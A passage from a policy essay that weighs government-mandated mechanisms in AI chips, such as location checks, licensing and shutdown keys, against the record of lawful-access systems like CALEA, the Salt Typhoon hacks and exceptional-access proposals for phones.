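Carriers keep call records for their own business, so the hackers could have stolen those even if CALEA had never existed. The third loss clearly involves lawful access, though police would send carriers court orders even without a law on network design. The compromised conversations are harder to classify. Senator Wyden's office (2025) said the hackers "co-opted" the wiretap system and accessed politicians' phone calls. If so, a foreign intelligence service used a function built for American police to listen to American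 candidates. The FBI and CISA statement did not attribute the compromised conversations to that system.

A senior FBI official told reporters in December 2024 that wiretap systems were one of several targets and not necessarily how the hackers got in. At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had been elsewhere in the network before they reached the wiretap equipment. The FCC concluded a year later that the attackers had relied on publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Even Wyden's office, which stressed the misuse of the wiretap system, blamed the carriers' poor security for the incident as a whole. On this evidence, CALEA didn't cause the break-ins but probably made them more damaging.

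The government had some warning. A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 described "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but Gallagher found that CISA kept it from the public for four years. Wyden believes that earlier publication would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions, though that may be optimistic. A former official told Gallagher that one weakness covered in the report had helped the hackers scout their targets, but that official and another said it had not given them access to American networks.

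An FBI cyber official said in February 2026 that Salt Typhoon still posed a broad threat to companies and government, according to CyberScoop (2026). *Stranger Pings* (2026), published in August by the House Select Committee on China, presents the results of an investigation prompted by the hacks. Its three key findings concern Chinese state-owned carriers that kept equipment and connections in American networks after regulators had restricted them. None of the findings concerns wiretap functions. China's embassy replied that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Defense One (2026).

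The FBI has had trouble protecting its own surveillance records too. On 17 February 2026 it began investigating an intrusion into networks it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance, according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). The affected system held data on whom the FBI's targets were contacting, though not what they said. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported that the intruders probably saw the targets' phone numbers. The FBI said the intruders got in through a third party. Reports linked the hack to China, but the FBI did not publicly confirm this. No carrier's wiretap function seems to have been at fault, so the case is more relevant to proposals for officials to hold keys or records, because the agency that lost control of this data specialises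 in catching foreign spies.

### The missing denominator

Five incidents in about thirty years could mean that lawful-access systems are dangerous or that they are remarkably safe. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell which, namely how many such systems have run without misuse and for how long. Hundreds of phone companies have presumably operated wiretap functions for years without a known scandal, and they don't appear in lists of cases.

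The count of incidents is unreliable as well, because successful spies try not to be noticed. Let k be the number of known cases, N the number of system-years (one system running for one year counts as one), and d the share of misuse that eventually becomes public. The yearly rate of misuse per system is then roughly:

k / (N × d)

These example rates use a k of 5 and invented values for the other inputs. With 1,000 system-years and half of all misuse becoming public, the rate is 1% a year. With 10,000 system-years and the same share becoming public, it is 0.1%. With 1,000 system-years and a tenth of misuse becoming public, it is 5%. These guesses are all defensible, and the highest rate is fifty times the lowest.

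There are reasons to think d is low. The Greek tapping was discovered because text messages were not delivered. Many of the systems that Salt Typhoon breached did not keep adequate logs, and American officials admitted in December 2024 that they could not say whether the hackers had left. The known victims include a prime minister and a future president, whose phones investigators examine more closely than most people's. A corrupt employee who tapped a former wife or a business rival might never be discovered.

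Even the number of cases, k, depends on how one counts. Counting Salt Typhoon as nine American cases instead of one would raise the total from 5 to 13. Neither figure is wrong, but one group carried out all nine intrusions in a single campaign. An estimate that treated them as independent would understate the chance of many companies being breached together.

The record therefore can't be used to estimate how likely the next system is to be misused. It does show that legal safeguards and professional operators aren't always enough to keep intruders out, because the victims include large carriers, Google and the FBI. It gives little support to the claim that every access system will certainly leak.

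### Why governments keep wiretap systems

Supporters of lawful access can point out that societies keep their wiretap systems despite knowing about these failures. Courts still order taps, police still rely on them, and Congress has not repealed CALEA since Salt Typhoon. James Comey, then director of the FBI, argued that companies should address the security risks by building in access at the design stage rather than improvising once investigators arrived with an order.

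Abelson and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they did not oppose lawful surveillance as such. But the NSA's tests count against Comey's confidence in early design, because manufacturers had built those switches to provide access. Some senior officials also weighed the risks differently. Admiral James Winnefeld, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he would prefer secure networks even if they made the NSA's job harder.

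Acceptance is also weak evidence that the bargain is good. The public sees the benefits of wiretaps when prosecutors win convictions, but the harms are often secret. For example, CISA withheld a warning until 2026, so the public could hardly take it into account before then. A country may also keep a system mainly because replacing it would be expensive.

The FCC's response to Salt Typhoon shows how a duty to provide access can outlast attempts to secure it. In January 2025, five days before a change of administration, the commission ruled that CALEA obliged carriers to protect their networks against unlawful interception. That November, a new majority rescinded the ruling. It held that the law covered wiretaps inside carriers' switching premises, not security throughout their networks, and it preferred the voluntary improvements that carriers had promised. Commissioner Anna Gomez dissented,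 calling this "governing by hope rather than by duty". Carriers still have to provide wiretaps, and the older rules on who may activate one still apply. In September 2026, senators from both parties proposed voluntary security standards with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

A legislature that mandates access to AI chips could avoid this by putting the security duty in the same statute and making the access duty lapse if the security duty does.

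### A stolen list and a stolen key

A database of chip locations and a key that can shut chips down would both attract foreign intelligence services, because a single theft would affect many chips. Governments sometimes fail to protect valuable databases. In November 2026, for example, President Trump confirmed that hackers had broken into the FBI's national criminal database (Miller, 2026, *FBI's NCIC criminal database hacked, Trump confirms*).

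The theft of a chip list would resemble the theft of Google's surveillance records or the FBI's phone numbers. No chip would stop working, but the thief would have information that nobody could take back, and the owner might not notice the theft. The list would become less useful as companies moved or retired their chips, though that could take years.

A stolen shutdown key might go unused for years and then do great harm in an afternoon. A government that used the key would reveal that it had it, so it would make sense to wait for a war or a crisis. Years without an incident would therefore be weak evidence that the key was safe. A key that was a hundred times harder to steal than a list would still be the greater risk if its misuse did more than a hundred times as much damage.

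Under offline licensing, chips stop working when the issuer withholds a licence. A thief with the signing key could therefore defeat the export control by issuing licences that keep smuggled chips running, but could not switch off chips that the proper issuer continued to license.

Some thefts are also harder to recover from than others. Abelson and colleagues cite two examples. In 2011 hackers stole secret keys behind the security tokens that the company RSA sold for logging in to computers. Others later took personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, which Abelson and colleagues expected to give outsiders leverage over government employees for many years. A company can replace tokens, at some expense, but employees can't change the personal histories in their records. A stolen shutdown key could be replaced only if chips could accept a new one. If a design fixes the issuer's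 public key permanently in each chip, the owner might have to replace the chip.

The telephone cases all involved eavesdropping or stolen information, and none of the intruders is known to have used an access system to shut down a network. The cases give good reason to expect that if governments build a central record of where the world's AI chips are, somebody will eventually steal it. But they offer almost no evidence about how often somebody would steal and use a shutdown key.

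## Can tamper-resistant design keep a capability in the right hands?

Keeping a key inside tamper-resistant hardware makes it harder to steal. The hardware guards against people with no right to alter the device or read its secrets, including an owner who wants to escape a rule. It does not stop the lawful keyholder, or a government that can give the keyholder orders, because a properly working device carries out the keyholder's commands.

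In 2013 the FBI wanted to intercept the email of Edward Snowden, who had leaked NSA documents. Monteiro recounts that it obtained an order compelling an email provider, Lavabit, to hand over the private keys that protected connections to its service, so nobody had to break the encryption. To an engineer this looks much like theft by an employee, as the title of *A Court Order Is an Insider Attack* (Schneier, 2013) suggests, because in both cases somebody with legitimate access gives away what customers thought was safe. A commenter on the post pointed out that, unlike a thief, an administrator acting on a court order doesn't need to worry about leaving an audit trail. Logs that may deter a dishonest employee therefore don't deter one who is obeying the law.

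### How much of the hardware exists

Most of the evidence about stopping owners and thieves from tampering with AI chips comes from published designs, because few of the mechanisms exist as products. Ansari reviewed policy proposals from 2022 to 2026 and engineering research on secure hardware and chip supply chains, merged overlapping ideas into 20 mechanisms, and rated each by how close it is to practical use. The rating scale condenses the nine technology readiness levels that engineers use to track an invention from concept to finished product. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a simple version is much easier to build than a secure one.

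| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Physical inspection, export controls, cloud companies' billing records |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, a registry of chips |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but nobody has a working prototype | Computation meters on the chip, off-switches, flexHEG claims |
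| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Joint approval of training runs, networking limits built into chips |

Location checks do well partly because they are cheap. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

Even the top rating can depend on the owner cooperating. Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it against owners who try to disguise what they are doing, so Ansari gives a lower rating to a version that could work against such owners.

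Ansari then considered which mechanisms suit different kinds of agreement. A national regulator can do a lot with existing mechanisms, since cloud companies already keep customer records and can cut off a customer's access. A treaty among many states needs more, because the parties don't trust one another's records. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms such a treaty needs most are the least mature.

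This is true of functions inside chips, but less so of treaties in general. Ansari puts six mechanisms at the core of treaty verification, and four still need research and development: computation meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, flexHEG claims and off-switches. Physical inspection is ready now, and governments already control exports of some chip-making equipment. A treaty could therefore begin with inspectors and records of who makes and buys chips, though inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

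The bottom row of the table weakens the hope that joint control will answer the jurisdiction argument. The scheme closest to joint control on Ansari's list would let a large training run start only after several parties had signed. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled who would sign or what would happen if a signatory didn't respond.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Ansari's rule was to take the more cautious view where sources disagreed, but Ansari doesn't seem to have applied it strictly. One study that Ansari cites calls remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", while Ansari rates it a step higher on technical grounds. The broad ranking is more reliable than any single rating, because an off-switch that can withstand a hostile government is very likely harder to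 build than a registry.

### Time to build it and time to spread it

Ansari uses a schedule from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms. Chips with those mechanisms would take another four years to become common enough. If development began at the start of 2027, the mechanisms would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

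That may be too late, because a few governments can impose such functions on the world's AI chips only while very few companies can make the most advanced ones. Ansari guesses that this situation might last until about 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one.

Ansari concludes that governments should fund the research now but not pass laws that assume its results. The feasibility limit in the June text of the Chip Security Act is roughly consistent with this advice, but a law requiring off-switches inside every new chip would not be.

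James Petrie's plan to add licensing to existing chips through firmware would be much quicker. But the security features in those chips are meant to protect each cloud customer's work from other customers renting the same equipment, and designers of such systems generally don't account for sophisticated physical attacks. Under an oversight law, the most likely attacker is the chip's owner, who has the chip on the premises and as much time as necessary. The RAND researchers whom Ansari quotes say that the existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

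The record of similar products is also discouraging. Researchers have repeatedly found serious flaws in Intel's SGX, an older system for sealing off part of a processor, and they broke commercial trusted hardware again in 2025 and 2026.

### Seals and inspectors

Ansari argues that the hardware doesn't have to be unbreakable, because the protection it needs depends on the attacker. A company that wants to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software weaknesses, and signed firmware can deal with many of those. A well-funded private group might attack the chips themselves, but only some of them. Against both, the protection is sufficient if cheating costs more than complying.

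A state with specialist laboratories could probably defeat the protection on any single chip. Defeating it on thousands of chips, one by one, would be implausibly expensive even for a state. Ansari thinks the more serious danger from states is interference during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run at once.

Ansari would settle for tamper-evident hardware against a state. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count the nuclear material that states declare, visit sites, take environmental samples and study satellite images. They cannot stop a government from diverting uranium, but they can make it likely that other governments will find out.

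This could work for chips, as an invented example shows. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips in its declared data centres and has tampered with 1,000 of them, and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. The chance that their sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a close examination reveals tampering only half the time, the chance of catching the state is still about 78%. Had it altered 10,000 chips, a sample of just 30 would have a 96% chance of including one. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips, so a state that wanted to train a forbidden model would have to alter so many that inspectors would probably find one in a modest sample.

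Inspecting a sample of chips is much less likely to detect tampering if the state needs only one successful attack. Suppose that all the chips shared a secret, and that the state extracted it by damaging a single chip. A sample of 300 would then have a 0.3% chance of including that chip. Tamper-evident hardware therefore protects well against large-scale evasion, but poorly when a single leak of a secret would do the harm. This is a strong reason to give every chip its own keys, and to avoid storing any key that controls many chips on the chips themselves.

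Inspectors also need access to the chips. The IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects, but a smuggler in Shenzhen won't present stolen processors for examination. The useful evidence of smuggling is that chips are missing from their recorded location, which an inspector can establish by checking a list, without needing a seal. Ansari notes another weakness in the comparison, which is that chips aren't radioactive and so are harder to detect at a border than nuclear material.

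Finally, a seal shows only whether the owner has tampered with the chip. An official who holds the signing key can stop the chip without opening it, so an inspector would later find the seal intact.

### Phones that only the police could open

Restraining the keyholder is a problem that encryption researchers have worked on for longer than chip designers have. Their best-known attempts concern locked phones. Stefan Savage's *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018) proposed that each phone should keep a copy of its owner's passcode in a component that the phone can write to but not read. To get the passcode out, the police would have to meet several conditions:

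- they would need to have the phone itself, so that they couldn't search it remotely;
- they would have to hold it for a set period before the mechanism worked, which rules out a quick search while the owner is in another room;
- they would need an authorisation from the manufacturer that worked for that phone and no other;
- the phone would show a message when it started up, telling the owner what had happened.

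Savage saw the manufacturer, a company the phone's owner already trusts, as a check on the police. There would be no master key that opened every phone.

Ray Ozzie, a former Microsoft vice-president, had a similar plan called Clear, but without a waiting period. The manufacturer would create a pair of keys, put the public one in the phone and keep the private one in a vault. The phone would use the public key to encrypt a passcode that could unlock it. Police who had the phone and a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer, which would check the request, decrypt the passcode and send it back. Once the police used the passcode, the phone would permanently stop working as a phone, which would preserve the evidence and let the owner know that somebody had unlocked it.

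Ozzie presented his proposal at Columbia University in January 2018, and a cryptographer in the audience, Eran Tromer, found a serious flaw. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018) reported in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal* that Ozzie thought the problem fixable, and Savage later outlined some possible remedies. Bellovin and colleagues were more worried about the lack of detail than about this flaw. They argued that the outline is the easy part of a secure system, and that nobody can test a design until its details exist.

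Matthew Green raised a different objection in *A few thoughts on Ray Ozzie's "Clear" Proposal* (2018). The plan depends on a processor that reliably locks the phone forever, and Green said no such processor existed. Apple had spent about five years working on a chip with a similar job, limiting the number of passcode guesses, but by 2018 two companies were selling police a way to bypass it.

One of them, Grayshift, sold a tool that opened 300 phones for $15,000, or $50 a phone, according to Bellovin and colleagues. This is also a problem for Ansari's standard, because cheating may cost more than complying when each attacker has to work out the method alone, but become cheap once somebody turns the method into a product. An advanced AI chip is worth far more than a phone, so its owner could afford to pay much more than $50.

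### Guarding a key that people use every day

In both plans the manufacturer would hold a key that criminals and spies would badly want. Ozzie and Savage both reply that manufacturers already protect the keys they use to sign software updates.

*Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018), a National Academies report for American policymakers, accepts part of this. Manufacturers have strong procedures for updates, including controls that prevent any one person from releasing one. But the report considers an access key more useful to a thief. A thief with an update key still needs considerable skill to write malicious software that works on the target, and a well-designed phone installs updates only when it is unlocked. An access key would let the thief open any phone within reach, perhaps one that a visitor has left outside a secure meeting room.

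Green objected to the comparison because of how often police would need the access key, and the committee expected each manufacturer to receive thousands or tens of thousands of requests a year from the United States alone. Green also points out that a company can revoke an update key if it discovers that the key was stolen, whereas a spy agency that copied an access key might use it for years without anyone knowing. Even update keys leak all the time, Green says, so they are not a very comforting standard.

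According to Monteiro, Savage responded that a company could require several employees to be present before anyone used the key, and could record each use. Mayank Varia, a cryptographer who favours more research on exceptional access, suggested handling police requests on the same schedule as software updates.

Varia's suggestion is a better reply than it may look. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a key each time it takes the key out. Over ten years, a key taken out once a month has about a 0.12% chance of being lost, and one taken out 10,000 times a year has a 63% chance. If the company handled its 10,000 yearly requests in twelve monthly sessions, the risk would fall back to 0.12%, assuming that it depends on the number of sessions. But the police would sometimes wait a month for an answer, and employees would have to spot any fraudulent requests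 among the more than 800 in each session.

The National Academies committee did not say who was right. It observed that the two sides disagreed about how much the risk would grow and how to weigh it against the benefits. Green and Bellovin's side has the stronger case on the system that police wanted, which would answer many requests quickly. Savage's comparison holds only for a slower system, which the police might not think worth having.

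For AI chips, the answer depends on what the key does. A key that sends emergency shutdown commands, which a chip's owner could block, might sit in a vault for years. A key that signs licences would come out at every renewal. An issuer could sign 90-day licences in batches about four times a year, but if licences lasted one day, so that a refusal to renew took effect quickly, it would have to sign 365 batches. The faster the issuer wants to be able to stop a chip, the more often it has to take out the key, which makes the key harder to guard.

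### An order that the keyholder has to obey

Good design can make a capability much harder to steal, use in secret or use on everybody at once. Savage's phone does all three to some extent, but it offers much less protection to someone whose own government has bad intentions and the law on its side.

If police in a repressive country arrest a journalist, they have the phone and can hold it through the waiting period. The message on the screen tells the journalist little that wasn't already fairly obvious. The limit of one phone at a time doesn't help the journalist either, although it protects the millions of people the police haven't arrested, which is a real advantage over a system that could search all their messages. The manufacturer could still protect the journalist by refusing to authorise the search, but the jurisdiction argument exists because companies often can't refuse. In *Ray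 Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*, Schneier similarly objects that Ozzie's plan solves none of the policy problems.

The National Academies committee thought foreign governments would pose a much smaller threat if unlocking a phone required having it in hand. A spy agency in another country would have to steal the phone or wait for its owner to visit. A remote off-switch for chips removes this safeguard. The keyholder can shut down a chip in a Danish data centre from Washington, or from wherever somebody has put pressure on the keyholder.

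Charles Wright and Varia tried to do without the manufacturer by proposing what they call crumple zones, in which breaking an encrypted message is possible but very expensive. As Monteiro explains, anyone who wanted to read messages would first have to spend hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars on computing, then between $1,000 and $1 million for each message. Ordinary criminals couldn't afford the initial expense, and mass surveillance would be very expensive too, since a million messages at $1,000 each would cost a billion dollars. Governments would have no keyholder to threaten. But the design separates governments from everyone else by their wealth, so a rich dictatorship would get in more easily than a poor democracy. Varia acknowledges that the design doesn't try to distinguish one government from another.

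Another design, "judge, jury and encryptioner", relies on the public. A group of institutions, such as courts and charities, would have to jointly approve each request. The police would then have to find randomly chosen citizens and get physical access to their devices to complete the unlocking. The process is deliberately laborious so that the police would search few phones and people would notice the searches. Its inventors admit that it would fail if the police secretly coerced all the institutions or routinely silenced the chosen citizens, and the worst governments do such things.

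Varia (2018), who wants this research to continue, gives perhaps the most telling evidence in *A Roadmap for Exceptional Access Research*. Varia lists safeguards that could ease most of the objections, including narrow targeting, public accountability, approval by several institutions and a technical limit on the number of searches. But Varia calls the effect on other countries "irremediable", because governments with less respect for their citizens can copy what the United States requires. Varia also thought no existing proposal was strong enough to use. Monteiro found in 2026 that researchers on different sides of the debate, including Savage, agree that none is ready for billions of phones.

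Critics tend to overlook Varia's argument that a careful design might allow less surveillance, with more accountability, than the crude systems already in use. By Varia's account, more than half of the world's people live in countries whose laws require companies to be able to recover encrypted data. If a bad government is going to demand access anyway, its citizens could be better off with a system that opens one phone at a time and tells the owner. But such a government might not accept those limits, since it would have little reason to prefer them to the system it has.

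A lawful order may be easier to resist with another law than with better hardware. In 2025, after the British order to Apple became known, Green and Alex Stamos proposed that the United States forbid American companies to build encryption backdoors at the request of foreign governments. A company could then tell a foreign ministry that compliance was a crime at home. The ministry could still fine the company or threaten its local staff, but it could no longer expect quiet cooperation. Congress could write a similar rule for the keys to AI chips, though that rule would not protect a chip's owner from the American government.

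Some of Savage's safeguards would also be awkward to combine with a kill switch. Requiring a separate approval for each data centre would make it harder to shut down a whole country's computing at once, but an authority facing a dangerous model running in six data centres would need six approvals. A waiting period would give an owner time to go to court before the chips stopped. Sponsors want emergency shutdown powers for cases when there is no time to wait, so they would probably have to give up the delay, and with it the owner's best chance of stopping a wrongful order before it took effect.

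## How far do chips and models resemble encrypted messages?

Nearly all the evidence about mandated access comes from phones, messages and telephone networks. No government is known to have required an off-switch in AI chips, so how much we can learn from this evidence about AI depends on how similar the technologies are. Chips differ from encrypted messages in several ways that strengthen the case for mandates, and in a few that make a mandate more dangerous. Model weights are files, and in most respects they are more like encryption software than like chips.

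### A few factories and any number of copies

Encryption software is largely published mathematics, and governments have found it hard to restrict. Monteiro recounts that in 1977 an NSA official warned an engineers' association that its planned symposium on information theory would break arms-export rules, but the symposium went ahead. Encryption can also spread quickly once companies want it. The share of internet traffic protected by TLS, the usual encryption for websites, rose from 40% in 2016 to 80% in 2019.

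Unlike encryption software, AI chips can't be downloaded. The Taiwanese company TSMC made more than 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS. The research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90%, by value, of two other essential inputs: high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. Only three large companies make this memory, and all have effectively sold out, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. The same four designers used only about 12% of advanced processor production, since phones and PCs need it too. A rule applied to high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging would therefore affect few products besides AI chips.

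This concentration makes a mandate much harder to escape than the Clipper Chip was, and more dangerous if the wrong government gets control of it. Someone who distrusts one messaging app can install another, but a company that distrusts the dominant chip maker has few alternatives, and a stolen key to that maker's chips could affect a large share of the world's AI computing.

Concentration doesn't guarantee control either. CSIS reports that Huawei allegedly got more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Ball thinks China will inevitably build its own supply chain for advanced chips, and that on-chip mandates would give it another reason to hurry. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's innovation. If these predictions are right, a mandate would gradually become less effective, starting in the country that most worries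 its sponsors.

Weights have no such bottleneck. Training a leading model takes scarce chips, but anyone who has the weights can copy them to a hard drive. Ball estimated in 2025 that the cost of a given AI capability falls about tenfold within a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million next year and $1 million the year after. A shutdown law for models has the same weakness as a law on encryption software, because it restricts companies that obey it but does little about copies that other people already hold.

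### Data centres and the people who use them

Exceptional access would have affected billions of phones. High-end AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2023, and most people will never own one. Officials could inspect a good share of the large data centres in person, which they could never do with phones. The chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. O'Gara and colleagues assume a working life of about three years, so if the next generation of chips fixed a flawed mechanism, most data centres might be rid of it within a few years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy worries about the chips that stay in use after that, because security teams already struggle to protect old equipment.

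But the number of chips understates how many people a mandate could affect. Searching a phone exposes its owner and the people who wrote to them. If 10,000 chips answer questions for 5 million customers (figures chosen only for illustration), a reporting function that recorded how customers used the chips could expose all 5 million, an average of 500 people per chip. Most of them would never know which chips had handled their requests.

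The difference in scale may also shrink. O'Gara and colleagues say that regulators would have to reconsider which chips to monitor if people could train dangerous models on cheaper hardware. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, although nobody knows whether this method can keep up with the leading models. Ansari also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over all such computing. This seems too strong while the most capable models still need very large clusters of chips. If that changed, regulators would have to let the rule become ineffective or extend it to ordinary computers, and extending it would bring back most of the objections to exceptional access.

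US export controls show how quickly a narrow rule can grow. Officials presented them as a "small yard, high fence" around a few products. Within about two years, as Ball recounts, the Biden administration had proposed to regulate large data centres and the use of leading models in every country. The Commerce Department later announced that it was withdrawing that framework, so such rules can also shrink.

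### Wiretaps have to be secret

Governments keep wiretap orders secret because a wiretap is useless once its target knows about it, but secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find flaws or challenge abuses. Clipper's algorithm was classified too. To reassure the public, the government let outside experts examine it, but Monteiro notes that some critics thought the reviewers were too close to the NSA.

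Engineers can publish how a location check works and invite anyone to test it, because a smuggler who knows the method still can't make a signal travel faster than light. The think tank CNAS (2024) argued that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring nor insecure back doors. In a later report, CNAS (2024) contrasted Clipper with Apple's Secure Enclave, a component of iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate firmware and operating systems to run. Both are security functions built into hardware, but the Secure Enclave protects the customer, while Clipper gave officials access. Limits agreed in a treaty have to be public at least to the parties, because each wants to check that the others comply.

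The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which defends the bill, gives three reasons why a location check would not be another Clipper: it needs no new hardware, it can't read the owner's data, and companies would run it openly, with unclassified reports to Congress. The second reason is the strongest. The first is less reassuring, because a function added by one software update can be changed by the next. The third only partly fits the bill's June text, which would let Commerce keep its own record of every covered chip's location and user. The fund also says that the act explicitly forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only establishes that the act doesn't require them.

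An open mechanism can still be used secretly. If an intelligence service demanded a company's location records, the chips' owners might never find out. They would notice immediately if their chips were shut down, even if they didn't know who had ordered it. Years without a known incident would therefore be much better evidence that nobody had used a shutdown switch than that nobody had misused location records.

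### Messages, locations and the power to stop a machine

The comparison with messages clearly favours supporters of location checks on the sensitivity of the information exposed. Exceptional access exposes what people say to one another, which in some countries is enough to send them to prison, while a location check exposes roughly where a company keeps its equipment. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports supporters' argument that such functions are not unusual, since iPhones have them too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that chip operators already collect power and temperature readings for each chip, and that power readings could reveal a company's training schedule.

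Usage reporting, in which a chip or cloud company tells officials what people do with its chips, could expose very little or a great deal. A signed statement that a cluster stayed below a computing limit reveals almost nothing about anyone. But a log of customers and their requests could be as sensitive as private messages, because people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. The lessons from encryption apply almost unchanged to such a log.

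Message encryption has no close parallel to a shutdown function. Exceptional access would have let governments read messages, but not stop a bank or a laboratory from working. The history of encryption is therefore much better evidence of how governments behave when they want information than of how they would behave if they could disable one another's computers. The alleged limits on Ukraine's satellite terminals may be a better guide to that, but the facts are still in dispute.

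The mechanisms also differ in how much a mandate would add to what the company can already do. Apple had designed its strongest iCloud encryption so that Apple itself could not read the data, and an order to restore access would have removed that protection. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that, according to James Petrie, Nvidia's documentation shows its processors already contain the key needed for location checks. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool has since shown that these checks work on a large number of its chips. Nvidia would therefore find it hard to tell a foreign ministry that it cannot locate those chips, even without the Chip Security Act.

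### Mistakes that officials can undo

Nobody can make a stolen message private again, but an issuer that wrongly refuses a licence can grant it the next day, and the chip will work as before. A judge can order an official to renew a licence, so courts are more useful against wrongful shutdowns than against leaks, at least in countries where governments obey court orders.

Even a short shutdown can be expensive. Suppose officials wrongly stop 10,000 chips for three days, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. The lost computing would be worth about $2.2 million. A company training a model could resume from its last saved copy, so it might not lose much more than that. A hospital or power grid could be in far more trouble. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a shutdown could put lives at risk if the systems that depend on the chips have no safe way to fail. There is no recorded case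 of this happening, but if people did die, turning the chips back on would not reverse the harm.

Some shutdowns would be accidents. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare false alarms from tamper sensors could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip had a one-in-a-million daily chance of a false alarm, a cluster of 100,000 would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one on any given day. The owner would lose only some time if the sensor pauses the chip, but would have to replace the chip if the sensor blows its fuses.

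Handing over weights is the hardest kind of access to reverse. A leaked message's contents don't change, but whoever has a leaked model can use it for new work, including tasks nobody foresaw when officials copied it.

### The cost of doing without

Police said they would be unable to solve serious crimes without exceptional access. Some investigations did suffer, but Monteiro's history suggests that officials overstated the problem. The FBI first said it could not open about 7,500 phones, then revised the number to between 1,000 and 2,000. In the best-known case, it asked a court to make Apple help unlock the iPhone of a gunman in an attack that killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI then announced that a third party had helped it unlock the phone. More than 2,000 American agencies have bought tools for unlocking phones, which gave police an imperfect alternative to exceptional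 access.

Officials trying to stop chip smuggling also have alternatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund values the estimated 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 at $5–7 billion. It argues that without tracking, the United States must either restrict exports to whole regions or tolerate large-scale smuggling. But the bill accepts site inspections in place of signals, and Rehman points out that inspections would work much better if they were unannounced, as in nuclear inspections. The case for some kind of check is therefore stronger than the case for putting one inside the chip.

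The hardest comparison involves AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Let L be the damage, q the yearly chance that a government's switch would prevent a disaster that nobody else would have prevented, and M the expected yearly harm from misuse of the switch. The switch is worth having if:

q × L > M

If, for illustration, L were $10 trillion and q were one in 10,000, the switch would be worth $1 billion a year. If q were one in a million, it would be worth only $10 million. Supporters tend to stress L, which is far larger than the stakes of any police investigation. The disagreement is mostly about q, which excludes cases in which the developer itself would have stopped the system or the system was running on computers that the switch could not reach. Nobody has a good estimate of q, and the FBI's figures are a reason to ask officials how they arrived at theirs.

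### What a secure mechanism leaves unanswered

Critics of exceptional access used to be accused of putting privacy ahead of public safety. They replied that access would make everybody less safe, since criminals and foreign spies would exploit it too. Monteiro thinks this reply was valuable but can't support the whole objection. If insecurity is the only problem with exceptional access, the objection no longer applies once somebody invents a version that is secure enough.

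The law Monteiro imagines would require access to phones but forbid police to buy hacking tools. It might make phones safer overall by weakening the market for software flaws. If it did, anyone who equated privacy with security would have to say the law expanded privacy, even though it had transformed the state's power to search people's phones.

The reaction to Apple's photo scanner is evidence that critics already care about more than security. David Forsyth, one of the reviewers Apple chose, wrote that its approach "preserves privacy better than any other I am aware of". *Bugs in our Pockets* did not claim that Apple's approach was less secure than scanning photos on a company's servers. Its main objection was to searching everyone without suspicion, which it said "crosses a red line". Monteiro finds that objection persuasive, and also sees something intrusive in a phone that treats its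 owner as an adversary. Monteiro writes only about encryption and doesn't offer a full theory of what privacy is beyond security.

The same reasoning applies to AI chips. Even if nobody could steal a licensing scheme's key and no foreign government could use it, a Danish company would still need somebody else's permission to run machines it had paid for. The issuer could bargain by threatening to withhold licences without ever doing so, and the company might avoid offending the issuer just in case. Making the key more secure would not change this, and might strengthen the issuer's position. Ansari similarly concludes that better engineering alone cannot resolve the conflicts over privacy and sovereignty. Joint control would divide the power among several governments, but countries outside the group would still be subject to it.

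This doesn't make every such power wrong. There is less reason to leave a data centre alone than a person with a phone, and governments already license banks, aircraft and power stations. Monteiro's point applies most strongly to detailed usage reports, which concern people, and very little to a check that shows only which country a chip is in. Critics also lose an easy argument, because if security isn't the only thing that matters, a mechanism with some security risk might still be justified, provided the power it creates has a good enough purpose and proper limits.

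### The premises applied to each mechanism

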